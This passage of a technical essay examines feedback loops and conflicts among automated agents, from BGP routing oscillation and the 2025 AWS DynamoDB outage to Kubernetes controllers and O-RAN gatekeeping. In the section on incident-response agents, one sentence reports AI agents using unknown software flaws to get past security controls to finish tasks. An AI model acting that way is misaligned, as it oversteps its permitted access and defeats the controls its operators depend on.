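Gao and Rexford prove convergence by working through the hierarchy in two passes. The first pass moves up from customers to providers. A network's customer routes depend only on its customers' choices, which have already settled. The second pass moves down from providers to customers and covers the networks that found no customer route. Their providers have settled by then, and their peers offer them only customer routes, which settled in the first pass. No network has to wait for a choice that depends on its own. The guarantee still holds if any link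 or network fails.

Convergence should also be fairly quick. Sami and colleagues measured time in phases. In each phase, every network acts and receives updates from all its neighbours. Under Gao and Rexford's conditions, the number of phases is at most about twice the length of the longest chain of customers and providers. Nazer and Selvakumar repeat this result and give an estimate of about five links for the longest chain on the internet, which implies roughly ten phases.

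Under these rules, a network can still rank its customer routes in any order, and do the same with its peer and provider routes, without revealing its policy to anyone. Gao and Rexford also proved that it can rank peer and customer routes equally if groups of peers form a hierarchy in which no group is indirectly its own provider. They suggested using a public registry to check for forbidden cycles, which would need to record only which networks buy service from which.

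Networks mostly keep to these conditions because it is in their financial interest. A provider earns money from traffic it sends to a customer, but has to pay for traffic it sends through its own provider. A network that announced one provider's routes to another would carry traffic between them and have to pay both. Forbidden cycles are unlikely because networks usually buy connections from larger ones, and a national provider has little reason to buy from a city network. Gao and Rexford thought this might explain why BGP had not yet diverged in practice. AI agents that share infrastructure may have no such payments to align their choices.

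These incentives do not always hold, even on the internet. An owner may prefer a peer's route because the link to a customer is congested. Griffin and colleagues point out that one company often owns several networks, and restrictions that make sense between independent businesses may not make sense between its divisions. Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues (2023), in *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies*, found that some networks give neighbours of different business types the same preference, and that business relationships influence routes less than they used to. The conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary, so such policies can still be stable, but their owners have no guarantee of it.

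### Oscillation inside one company's network

Routes can also oscillate among routers that belong to one owner and follow the same policy. *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) Persistent Route Oscillation Condition* (McPherson, Gill and colleagues, 2002) traces one such problem to a number called the *multi-exit discriminator*, or MED. When two networks connect in several places, one can attach a MED to each connection to show where it prefers to receive traffic. Routers prefer the lowest MED, but they compare MEDs only between routes from the same neighbour, because each network chooses its own scale. Between otherwise equal routes from different neighbours, they choose the one with the closest exit inside their own network.

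In one example from McPherson and colleagues, two central routers, here called West and East, choose among three routes to the same destination. West learns of routes A and B from routers in its area, and East learns of route C from a router in its area.

| Route | Neighbouring network | MED | Distance from West | Distance from East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| B | Y | 1 | 4 | 5 |
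| C | Y | 0 | 13 | 12 |

When a router compares two routes at a time, B beats A because it is closer, A beats C because it is closer, and C beats B because it has a lower MED. As in rock, paper, scissors, no route beats both of the others.

West at first has only routes A and B, so it chooses B and announces it to East. East compares B with C, chooses C for its lower MED and announces it to West. West now has all three routes. C's lower MED eliminates B, and A is closer than C, so West chooses A and withdraws B. East then compares A with C, chooses A because it is closer and withdraws C. With C gone, West returns to B and the cycle starts again.

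If both central routers always had all three routes, both would choose A and stay with it. They oscillate because each announces only the route it is using, so its choice changes which routes the other receives. Large networks use such central routers, called route reflectors, because having every router exchange routes directly with every other would take too many connections.

McPherson and colleagues' preferred remedy is to assign greater distances to links between areas than to links within them. If the distance between West and East were 20 instead of 1, East would always find C closer than A and keep announcing C. West would then stay with A. A network's owner can also ignore MEDs altogether, but neighbours may not agree to this. *Solutions for BGP Persistent Route Oscillation*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, describes which extra routes routers must announce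 to stop the oscillation.

This problem has occurred in real networks. In a 2002 discussion among network operators, one operator reported that a routing table was changing about 1,000 times a minute and suspected MED oscillation. McPherson replied in *Survey on IBGP persistent route oscillation problem* (2002) that he knew of "more than a few" cases and expected operators to find others if they looked.

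### Stable states that nobody intended

BGP can also converge to the wrong state and stay there. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005) describes a company that buys its internet connection from two providers, here called Main and Backup. The company asks Backup to use its direct link to the company only if no other route exists. Backup is a customer of a larger provider, Upstream, which is a peer of Main.

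At first everything works as the company intended. Main announces its route to Upstream, and Upstream announces it to Backup. Backup sends traffic for the company through Upstream and Main, and leaves the direct link idle. When the link between Main and the company fails, Backup starts using the direct link and announces that route to Upstream, which passes it on to Main, so the company stays online.

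After the main link is repaired, Main announces its route to Upstream again. But Upstream now has a route through Backup, its customer, and prefers a customer's route to a peer's, such as Main's. Upstream therefore keeps that route and announces nothing new to Backup. Traffic from both networks keeps arriving over the backup link, although the main link works. Griffin and Huston call such a state a *wedgie*.

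Like the two networks discussed earlier, Backup and Upstream each prefer the route through the other, and the order of events determines which one gets its preferred route. Backup breaks the first of Gao and Rexford's conditions because, at the company's request, it ranks a customer's route below a provider's. Their rule for backup links gives routes over such links the lowest preference, but here Upstream has no information that the route crosses one.

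To restore the intended state, the company has to disconnect the backup link while it is carrying traffic. With two backup providers, the company may have to disconnect both backup links at the same time, although only one is in use. If it disconnects just the active one, the traffic moves to the other.

An operator could hardly work this out from local information, because it depends on the policies of distant networks. In *BGP Wedgies, and how to avoid them*, a talk to network operators, Griffin (2018) described the worst case as one in which no single group of operators knows enough to find the fault. Griffin and Huston did not estimate how common wedgies are, but expected them to become more common as networks formed more connections and wrote more detailed policies. A monitoring system that checks only for oscillation would not detect a wedgie.

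### Route flap damping

In the 1990s, many routes *flapped*, meaning they repeatedly disappeared and came back, often because of faulty links. The resulting messages overloaded routers. Engineers responded with *route flap damping*, which makes a router temporarily ignore an unstable route. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) lists the method's goals, which include preventing sustained oscillation without slowing convergence for routes that generally behave well.

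A router with damping keeps a penalty score for each destination and neighbour. By default, Cisco routers add 1,000 points for a withdrawal and 500 for a change of route, and the score halves every 15 minutes. When the score exceeds 2,000, the router suppresses the route until the score falls below 750 or an hour has passed.

*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) found that damping could suppress a route after a single interruption. In its example, network 1 provides the only connection to a destination. Networks 2 to 5 all link to network 1 and to one another, and network X links only to 5. When 1 withdraws its route, networks 2 to 5 cannot detect that every alternative also depended on 1, so they try old routes through one another. Network 5 sends X three different dead routes in turn, the last through 3, 4, 2 and 1, and then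 a withdrawal.

X has received three changes of route and one withdrawal, for a total of just under 2,500 points. When network 1 comes back, X ignores the working route until the score falls to 750, which takes about 26 minutes at Cisco's settings. X has no other way to reach the destination in the meantime. Under the settings European operators recommended at the time, a single withdrawal and return could suppress a route for up to an hour.

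Each router in this example applies its damping rule correctly. The rule treats many messages as a sign of many faults, but the surrounding network can turn one fault into several messages. Mao and colleagues proposed that routers ignore a series of steadily worsening routes, which is typical of the search for alternatives after a failure. This change removed the unwanted suppression in all the networks they tested.

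Damping cannot resolve a conflict between policies; the oscillation would just run in "slow motion", as Griffin and colleagues put it. Other flapping also continued with damping on. *Announcing BGP troubleshooting work for ISPs*, a message from researchers who worked with AT&T, reported that persistently flapping routes still caused more than 15 per cent of the updates they analysed.

European operators advised against damping in 2006. In *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) found that at least 9 per cent of the networks they measured still used damping, mostly with outdated default settings.

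### How common persistent instability is

Most routes are stable, and a small number cause much of the disturbance. APNIC's *BGP updates in 2025* (2026) reports that fewer than 5 per cent of the unstable address blocks caused half of all BGP updates in December 2025. Fifty of the networks that announce addresses accounted for a third of the updates for IPv4, the older and still widely used form of internet address. Unstable routes took 20 to 45 seconds on average to settle, but some appeared to have configurations that stayed highly unstable for weeks.

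These figures do not measure how many of the unstable routes have conflicting policies. In 2002, Griffin and colleagues did not know whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability others had observed, and Mao and colleagues knew of no actual case. Gao and Rexford's conditions would explain why such cases are rare, but some may also have gone unnoticed because they are hard to identify.

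Flapping can start without any policy conflict. In *Experimental Observations and Analysis of BGP Route Flapping Dynamics*, Cereceda, But and Branch connected 20 small networks of Cisco routers and overloaded one link with ordinary traffic. Neighbouring BGP routers send each other regular messages to confirm that they are still connected, and some of these messages were lost in the congestion. When a router received none for 180 seconds, it treated the connection as lost and withdrew the routes it had learned from that neighbour. The routers then reconnected and announced the routes again, until congestion broke the connection once more. The same pattern of flapping appeared in every network beyond the overloaded link, and heavier congestion made it more frequent and more regular.

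A distant operator would have trouble telling this from a Bad Gadget, because both appear as a route that keeps changing. Griffin and colleagues describe an extension to BGP that would distinguish the two by adding to each announcement a history of the route changes that led to it. In a policy conflict, this history eventually contains a cycle, which identifies the networks involved. If routers also rejected any route with such a cycle in its history, BGP would always converge, but some networks would have to give up routes they prefer.

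## The October 2025 Amazon Web Services outage

In October 2025, programs that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had built to work together brought down many of its services for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage through the automation in the company's Northern Virginia data-centre region. The agents were conventional programs with fixed rules, not AI.

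The outage involved three different failures in succession. Two agents raced to update the same record and left it empty. The software that manages physical servers then suffered a congestion collapse. Finally, health checks alternated between passing and failing until an automatic safeguard took working machines out of service.

| Pacific time, 19–20 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | The internet address of DynamoDB, a database service, disappears |
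| 12:38 am | Engineers trace the fault to the address records |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the records; the server manager starts to recover but collapses |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit the server manager's incoming work and begin restarting its machines |
| 5:28 am | The server manager recovers and passes a backlog to the network software |
| 6:52 am | Monitoring detects the alternating health checks |
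| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off the automatic safeguard |
| 10:36 am | New servers receive their network settings at normal speed again |
| 1:50 pm | Customers can launch servers normally |
| 2:09 pm | Engineers switch the safeguard back on |

Engineers repaired the original fault in just over two and a half hours. Nearly 12 more hours passed before AWS considered the event over.

### An old plan replaces a new one

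The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB runs on so many machines that AWS automates its DNS records. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a plan listing which machines should receive traffic and what share each should get. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. They work independently in separate groups of data centres, so if one fails, the others can carry on.

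Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates DynamoDB's names one after another, retrying whenever another Enactor is updating the same name. This is usually quick, but on 19 October one Enactor was unusually slow. The table shows what happened, using invented plan numbers.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use for DynamoDB's main name |
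|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 | – | 99 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying at other names | Checks that plan 140 is newer than the last one | 99 |
| 3 | Keeps retrying at other names | Applies plan 140 to every name | 140 |
| 4 | Applies plan 100 to the main name | Starts to clean up old plans | 100 |
| 5 | – | Deletes plan 100 because it is so old | None |

Deleting the plan removed every address behind the main name, so programs could not use that name to find DynamoDB. It also left the records inconsistent, which prevented all three Enactors from applying any later plan, and people had to repair the records by hand. Running three Enactors protected AWS against losing one, but all three depended on the same shared state.

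The slow Enactor had made the required check, but the result was out of date by the time it wrote the plan. Checking again just before each write would make this less likely but wouldn't rule it out. For example, the slow Enactor could find plan 99 in use, and the fast one could then write plan 140 before the slow one wrote plan 100.

The comparison and the write have to be *atomic*, which means that no other agent can act between them. If v is the number of the plan in use and p is the number of the plan an Enactor wants to apply, the DNS service would follow the rule

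replace v with p only if p > v; otherwise refuse.

Every successful write then raises v, so an old plan can never replace a newer one, however slow an Enactor is. At step 4, the service would compare 100 with 140 and reject the write. The clean-up would also be safe, because it starts only after every name has plan 140 or newer, and it deletes only much older plans.

AWS already used atomic writes to ensure that each name received a complete plan, but the Enactors compared the plans' ages in a separate, earlier step. AWS said it would fix the race condition but did not say how. *What caused the large AWS outage?*, in the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, lists other questions AWS left unanswered, including why one Enactor slowed down and whether the same race had happened before.

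An atomic check is an admission rule that would work just as well if the Enactors were learned agents. It prevents stale writes but not conflicts between agents with incompatible aims.

### Stale readings in Kubernetes

Similar mistakes occur in Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software on groups of servers, or *clusters*. Its agents, called controllers, repeatedly compare the state of the cluster with a desired state and correct any difference. They often work from a stored copy of the cluster's state, which may be out of date.

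In *Sieve*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested ten popular controllers by crashing them and by delaying or hiding information. They found 46 new bugs, 19 of them from stale information. In one test, they shut down a database cluster, created a new one with the same name, and connected its controller to a server that still held the old state. The controller read an instruction to delete the old cluster and deleted the new one, along with its data.

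A controller can avoid some of these errors if each deletion request includes the version number of the state the controller last observed. The data store checks that version before deleting anything, which is the kind of atomic check the Enactors lacked. In the database example, the controller also needed to identify clusters by a unique number instead of a name.

Kubernetes developers (2026) have since given four built-in controllers a way to check how recent their stored copy is. *Garen* (2026) examines 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers and finds many still unresolved, partly because developers reject fixes that would slow the system or break existing software.

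### The server manager's collapse

AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual servers, called instances, which run on physical machines. The DropletWorkflow Manager, a program within EC2, keeps a *lease* on each machine, a time-limited record that it manages that machine. To keep the lease, it has to check the machine every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Running instances kept working, but EC2 could not place new ones on machines whose leases had expired.

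When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 am, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole region. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before it could complete them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". The internet had the same kind of failure in 1986.

AWS gives no figures for the queue, but an example shows how this can happen. Suppose a manager can process 100 attempts a minute, attempts expire after five minutes, and 2,000 machines need leases at once. In the first five minutes, the manager sets up 500 leases. The other 1,500 attempts then expire, and 1,500 new ones join the queue behind them. If the manager still has to process the expired attempts, it takes 15 minutes to reach the new ones. By then those have expired too, so the manager spends all its time on expired attempts and never sets up another lease. The queue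 grows from 2,000 attempts to 3,000 after five minutes, 4,000 after ten and 5,000 after 15.

If engineers empty the queue and admit 400 machines at a time, each batch takes four minutes and every attempt succeeds. The same manager can then set up all 2,000 leases in 20 minutes.

AWS's engineers eventually did much the same, but they had no established procedure for this failure and tried several other measures first. At 4:14 am they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager, which cleared their queues. All the leases were restored 74 minutes later.

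### Overload that outlasts its cause

The server manager stayed overloaded after DynamoDB had recovered. Engineers call this a *metastable failure*, a term from *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues. In such a failure, a temporary trigger, such as a surge in demand, overloads a system, and the system's reaction then keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone.

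Bronson and colleagues distinguish between a stable state, in which a system recovers from any temporary overload, and a vulnerable state, in which it works normally until a large enough trigger occurs. Operators often choose the vulnerable state because it costs less to run. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90 per cent of requests, so together they can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

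Five months before the outage, researchers at AWS and elsewhere had simulated a metastable failure in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025). In their example, a server can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. The server recovered when its queue could hold only 35 requests, but when the queue could hold 150, it had still not recovered half an hour later.

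The shorter queue helps because the server rejects excess requests instead of making them wait too long. A request at the back of a queue of 150 waits about 15 seconds, by which time the client has given up and sent another. Five requests a second, each sent up to six times, can produce 30 a second, three times what the server can handle. A request at the back of a queue of 35 waits about 3.5 seconds, so the server answers it before the client gives up.

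Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. These included at least four of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and operators usually had to reduce the load to end them. The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers had to judge which failures to include.

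### Health checks that removed working machines

After the server manager recovered, EC2 could launch instances again, but the program that sends them their network settings had a large backlog. New instances therefore started without a working connection.

This affected the Network Load Balancer, a service that spreads incoming traffic over many machines. A separate system regularly checks those machines and removes any that fail. During the outage, the checking system put new instances into service before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancer and the machines behind it were healthy. The system removed those machines from DNS and returned them when the next check succeeded.

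These repeated changes added to the load on the checking system, and its checks began to run late. The delays triggered automatic failover, a safeguard that directs traffic away from a group of data centres that appears to have failed. For example, if each of three groups can carry 40 per cent of an application's traffic and failover removes one, the other two can carry only 80 per cent, and the remaining fifth cannot be served.

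At 9:36 am, engineers switched off automatic failover, and the healthy machines came back into service. The network backlog lasted for another hour, so it is unclear whether the health checks would have kept alternating between passing and failing without the backlog. This failure was therefore not clearly metastable, unlike the server manager's collapse.

The failed checks also caused automation to shut down instances that Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs, depended on, while EC2 was struggling to launch replacements. In Redshift, a data analysis service, some machines could not renew their login credentials during the DynamoDB outage. Redshift's automation tried to replace the machines, but EC2 could not supply new ones. The unfinished replacements prevented customers from using the affected databases, some until 4:05 am on 21 October.

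### A cluster manager that kept replacing its workers

A health check can also contribute to the overload that makes it fail. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) describes an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager was meant to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server regularly sent a short message, or *heartbeat*, to show it was working. When a server missed its heartbeat, the manager put it to sleep and woke another.

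Some servers crashed, and the rest became so overloaded that they missed heartbeats too. The manager immediately put them to sleep, but their replacements took much longer to wake up. By the time the replacements were ready, the old servers were asleep, so the replacements became overloaded as well. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed ones had recovered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues define a *metastable fault* as a cycle of components in which each one's attempt to recover can set back the next. They measure each component's distance from its goal with a separate potential function. In the four-car example, every improvement lowered one shared total, but in a metastable fault, an action that brings one component closer to its goal can push another further away.

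Their solution is to delay the sleep commands. If D is the time a server needs to wake up and T is how long the manager waits for a heartbeat, the delay before a server goes to sleep must satisfy

delay > D + T.

With a wake-up time of 60 seconds and a heartbeat limit of ten seconds, the manager has to wait more than 70 seconds before putting an old server to sleep. The extra ten seconds are necessary because the manager may detect other silent servers, and start waking their replacements, up to ten seconds later. With this delay, all the replacements are active before any old server goes to sleep, so the overload ends and heartbeats resume.

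Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that this manager recovers from any temporary wave of crashes. They assume that crashed servers eventually return, that commands arrive reliably, and that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. The designer also needs a good estimate of D, but does not need to know in advance that overloaded servers miss heartbeats.

### Amazon's remedies

AWS announced a different remedy for each part of the outage.

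| Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Race between Enactors | Switch off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until engineers have fixed the race and added safeguards against incorrect plans |
| Collapse of the server manager | Add large-scale tests of how it recovers |
| Backlog of network settings | Limit incoming work according to the length of the queue |
| Removal of healthy machines | Limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger failover |

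The limit on incoming work acts on the same quantity as the shorter queue in Isaacs and colleagues' simulation. The limit on removals, like the ARPANET's cap on changes in cost, bounds the reaction to a false reading without making the reading more accurate. But the removal limit applies to each load balancer separately, so many of them reacting to the same false signal could still remove a lot of capacity in total.

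Testing the server manager may reveal another collapse before it affects customers, but testing alone does not change how the manager behaves. The tests also have to recreate the right conditions, because the manager worked well as long as only a few leases needed renewal at a time.

### What engineers can prove

Some properties of such software can be proved in advance. In 2024 Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil*, introduced a method for writing Kubernetes controllers together with computer-checked proofs. The main property they prove is *eventually stable reconciliation*. If the desired state stops changing, the controller eventually brings the cluster to that state and keeps it there. In logical notation, for every desired state d,

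□(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d)).

The symbol □ means "from now on, always" and ◇ means "at some point". The expression desire(d) is true when d is the desired state, and match(d) is true when the cluster is in state d.

This rules out many failures that are hard to find by testing. For example, one unverified controller had to create a network service and then a configuration file. If it crashed between the two steps, it would restart, detect the service and treat the file as already created. The cluster then never reached the desired state, no matter how many times the controller ran.

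One part of the proof shows that the controller reaches the desired state from any starting point once its surroundings are stable. The other shows that the surroundings eventually become stable, assuming that crashes and other faults stop at some point. Sun and colleagues used Anvil to verify three practical controllers, each needing between 4.5 and 7.4 lines of proof per line of program code.

The property would give only limited assurance about AWS's Enactors. The Planner keeps producing new plans, so the desired state never stops changing and, strictly speaking, the property guarantees nothing. In practice, a verified controller should still reach any desired state that stays the same for long enough. But the property would allow DynamoDB's address to disappear temporarily along the way. To rule that out, engineers would also have to prove a *safety property*, one that holds at every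 moment, such as "the plan in use never gets older". Anvil supports such proofs.

A larger problem is that the guarantee covers only one controller at a time. If one controller is set to maintain five copies of a program and another is set to maintain three, each could have a valid proof, because each would reach its target if the other stopped interfering. Together, they would keep adding and removing copies. Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out that Anvil's property excludes metastable failures by assumption, because it requires other components to stop disturbing the controller for long enough.

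Researchers have begun to study several controllers together. *Kivi* (Liu, Lim et al., 2024) models controllers that act on the same cluster and searches through every order in which their actions could occur. This can reveal conflicts that tests of single controllers would miss. The 2023 draft of *Kivi* covered six controllers and could not guarantee that a system was safe at every size.

*KUBEDIRECT* (2026) uses a formal verification language to check that a chain of controllers, each passing work to the next, eventually produces the right number of running programs. The guarantee holds only if all the controllers are repeatedly connected at the same time for long enough to pass messages from one end of the chain to the other.

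Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove more generally that a system cannot have a metastable failure unless it contains a cycle in which each component can set back the next. The proof resembles the one for routing without dispute wheels. Without a cycle, at least one component is safe from interference and reaches its goal. That component then stays fixed, which allows another to settle, and so on until all of them have settled.

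Engineers can look for such cycles by checking pairs of components instead of the whole system. But the theorem applies only if every component can reach its goal once the components that affect it have reached theirs. This excludes the controllers whose goals are five and three copies. Cycles also do not always cause failure, as the repaired cluster manager shows. Sun's *Research Statement* describes a longer-term aim to verify components separately and combine their proofs into a guarantee for the whole system.

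### AI agents that respond to outages

In the October outage, people had to repair what the automation could not. Companies now offer learned agents for this work, including the AWS and Microsoft agents described at the start. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes a NeuBird AI product that puts an AI agent in charge of incident response and calls in people when it needs their judgement. According to the company's president, the product can also find and install security fixes within seconds, subject to the customer's rules and approvals. These vendor claims come from an interview at a trade event and do not show how much freedom customers give the agent.

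Boris Tane wants AI agents to respond first to every fault and to call a person only when they cannot fix it. He has founded a company based on this idea, although he expects most teams not to adopt it. Hochstein responded in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (August 2026), arguing that such agents will handle many incidents well but make a few much worse.

Hochstein accepts that only a complex agent can handle a wide range of faults, but this complexity also makes its behaviour harder for people to predict. His main example is a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls and finish their tasks. He expects more capable agents to behave in even more complicated ways rather than more like humans.

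He worries that an agent will not recognise when it should ask for help. It may try several repairs, each making the fault worse, before anyone intervenes. People would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had changed, possibly while the agent was still making changes.

The AWS outage gives this concern some support. Engineers ended the false failovers by switching off the automation responsible, and they needed time to work out what to do even though the programs followed fixed rules. However, an AI agent might have diagnosed the empty DNS record in less than the 50 minutes people took. Hochstein's scenario is a forecast, and he cites no outage that happened this way.

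### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in November 2026 led many people to suspect that AI was involved. The outages affected Microsoft's email service, several large banks and the National Security Agency, and a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might have contributed.

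The organisations gave more ordinary explanations, collected in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026). JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug. The FAA said that a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Microsoft cited a months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity. Its servers became overloaded as they tried to recover, much as AWS's server manager had a year earlier.

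AI may have played an indirect part. It has made finding security flaws much faster, so companies are hurrying to install fixes before attackers exploit them. *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly installed fixes to the NSA and banking outages. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to help fix flaws that an Anthropic model had exposed. In this account, people approved and installed the fixes that caused the outages, though AI had found the flaws.

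Some engineers doubt that AI mattered even to that extent. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Walker that the outages were cascading failures of a kind that has existed for decades. Downdetector, a service that tracks outages, received its most problem reports in a year during the week to 16 November, but over 30 days it counted three major outages, compared with a typical five. These are early statements by companies, officials and outside experts, not the results of full investigations. In them, no one attributes an outage to AI agents undoing one another's changes.

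## Two automated agents dividing the capacity of a mobile cell

In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) deliberately set up a conflict in which two automated agents adjusted the same mobile phone cell and undid each other's changes. They then placed a gatekeeper called AURA between the agents and the network. Both agents followed fixed rules, but Natanzi and Tang expect AI agents from different companies to do such work in future, and they designed AURA to work with either kind.

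### Apps from different companies

A base station exchanges radio signals with the phones in its cell, the area it covers. Traditionally, one manufacturer supplied both the base station and the software that controlled it. The O-RAN Alliance, a consortium of equipment makers, operators and researchers, writes specifications for open radio access networks (O-RAN), in which an operator can combine equipment and control programs from several companies. Programs called *xApps* act at intervals of 10 milliseconds to one second, and *rApps* act more slowly. A single manufacturer can remove conflicts between its programs while designing them, but Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *xTRUCE* that O-RAN apps come from companies that do not design them together.

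*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) describes the Alliance's three kinds of conflict. In a *direct* conflict, two apps change the same setting. In an *indirect* conflict, they change different settings that affect each other or the same measurement, as when one app adjusts a base station's transmission power and another switches the station off. An *implicit* conflict is like an indirect one, except that the operator cannot observe the connection.

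The two agents in the AURA experiment had an indirect conflict over *resource blocks*, the small portions of radio spectrum that a base station assigns to phones. The cell had 51 blocks and two *slices*, groups of users with separate service targets. Each slice had a quota, the most blocks its users could receive at once, and a cap limited the total for both slices.

The latency agent adjusted the quotas. Every five seconds it checked the delay in slice 1, and if the delay exceeded 18 milliseconds, it raised that slice's quota by two blocks. It also raised slice 2's quota by two blocks if throughput there fell below 8 megabits per second (Mbps). When both slices were comfortably within their targets, it gradually lowered the quotas.

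The energy agent lowered the cap by two blocks if the phones used less than 72 per cent of it, and raised it by two blocks if they used more than 92 per cent. Neither agent had any information about the other.

### One turn of the loop

If the quotas add up to more than the cap, the base station scales them all down in proportion, which is how the energy agent can undo the latency agent's work.

Suppose the latency agent has raised slice 1's quota to 28 blocks, slice 2's quota is 18, and the cap is 48. The phones use 33 blocks on average, or 69 per cent of the cap, so the energy agent lowers the cap to 46 and then to 44. The quotas add up to 46, so the base station scales them down to 26.8 and 17.2. With less capacity, slice 1's delay grows. The latency agent raises its quota to 30, but after scaling, slice 1 gets only 27.5 blocks and slice 2 drops to 16.5. If the phones leave part of the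 larger quota unused, the energy agent has reason to cut the cap again.

Natanzi and Tang analyse this loop using best responses. For any cap, the latency agent's best response is the smallest quota that keeps the delay within its target. For any quota, the energy agent's best response is the largest cap that keeps utilisation at its target. Let s be the number of blocks the latency agent adds when the cap falls by one, and e the number the energy agent removes from the cap for each block added. The gain of one full turn is then

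g = s · e.

If g is 1.5, a cut of two blocks leads to further cuts of three blocks and then 4.5. If g is 0.5, the further cuts are one block and then half a block.

Their first proposition states that if g is greater than 1 and both agents act on delayed observations, the settings never come to rest and oscillate by at least

δ · ⌈τ/T⌉,

where δ is the size of one step, τ is the loop delay, T is the time between an agent's actions, and the brackets mean rounding up. The bracketed term is the number of steps an agent takes before it can observe the effect of the first. With steps of two blocks, a loop delay of about seven seconds and an action every five seconds, the minimum swing is 2 × 2 = 4 blocks.

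Natanzi and Tang only sketch their proof, and they don't rule out that the system settles somewhere other than the equilibrium. They argue that a system with finitely many settings must eventually repeat itself, and that it must cycle through at least two states because the equilibrium is unstable. In the two-server example, each correction overshot to the opposite side, but here a cut in the cap leads to another cut, so the settings may run to one extreme and stay there. Delay can still cause oscillation in such a system, but the sketch does not prove that it must. Natanzi and Tang also did not measure g in their experiment.

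### Three checks before a change takes effect

With AURA in place, the agents cannot change the network directly. They submit proposals, and AURA admits a proposal only if it passes three checks:

- **Feasibility.** After the change, the quotas must add up to no more than the cap, the cap must not exceed the cell's 51 blocks, and slice 1 must keep a guaranteed minimum.
- **Waiting time.** No agent may have changed the same setting in the past eight seconds.
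- **Minimum step.** The change must be at least one block.

If proposals conflict, AURA gives priority to those that bring slice 1's delay back to an acceptable level, then to those that improve throughput, then to those that save energy. It reports to an agent which check its proposal failed. Because these rules only govern which proposals are admitted, AURA can apply them without information about how an agent reaches its decisions.

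The waiting time has to be longer than the loop delay. Natanzi and Tang estimated this delay at about seven seconds, mostly the five seconds between actions. They directly measured only the quarter of a second it takes to put a change into effect. With an eight-second wait, the effect of a change should appear in the measurements before either agent changes the same setting again.

Fresh information and taking turns do not guarantee that agents will settle, since the three networks in the Bad Gadget had both and never settled. The second proposition therefore also relies on the priorities. It states that every admitted change improves the most important unmet objective without harming a more important one that is already met. The ranked list of objectives then serves as a potential function, so the improvements must end. Natanzi and Tang guarantee only that the final state is feasible, and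 it may be poor for either agent.

This proof is also a sketch, and the three checks do not guarantee everything it assumes. The waiting time applies to each setting separately, so the latency agent can change a quota one second after the energy agent has changed the cap, even though both settings affect the delay. The sketch also assumes that any proposal that harms a more important objective will fail the feasibility check, but AURA does not predict how a proposal will affect delay or throughput.

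For this pair of agents, the feasibility check removes the main source of trouble. It keeps the cap from falling below the sum of the quotas, so the base station never has to scale the quotas down. As a result, the energy agent can no longer take capacity from slice 1, regardless of when the agents act.

### What happened in the experiment

Natanzi and Tang ran working 5G software on one server, with simulated radio signals and two simulated phones. They first repaired the software, because the standard version acknowledged commands to change a slice but did not carry them out. After the repair, raising one phone's quota from 13 to 38 blocks increased its throughput from 17.0 to 43.1 Mbps.

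Each run lasted six minutes. After a minute of steady traffic, the load on slice 1 rose from 15 to 22 Mbps for 90 seconds and returned to 15 Mbps for 60 seconds, then the cycle repeated. Natanzi and Tang made five runs under each of four arrangements, and the table gives the averages. Movements are measured in blocks and exclude the first 40 seconds. The last two columns show the percentage of measurements that missed the target.

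| Arrangement | Movement of slice 1's quota | Movement of the cap | Slice 1 delay too long | Slice 2 throughput too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0 | 0 | 82.8 | 0.6 |
| Latency agent alone | 19.0 | 0 | 81.7 | 55.0 |
| Both agents | 10.4 | 8.4 | 84.5 | 40.2 |
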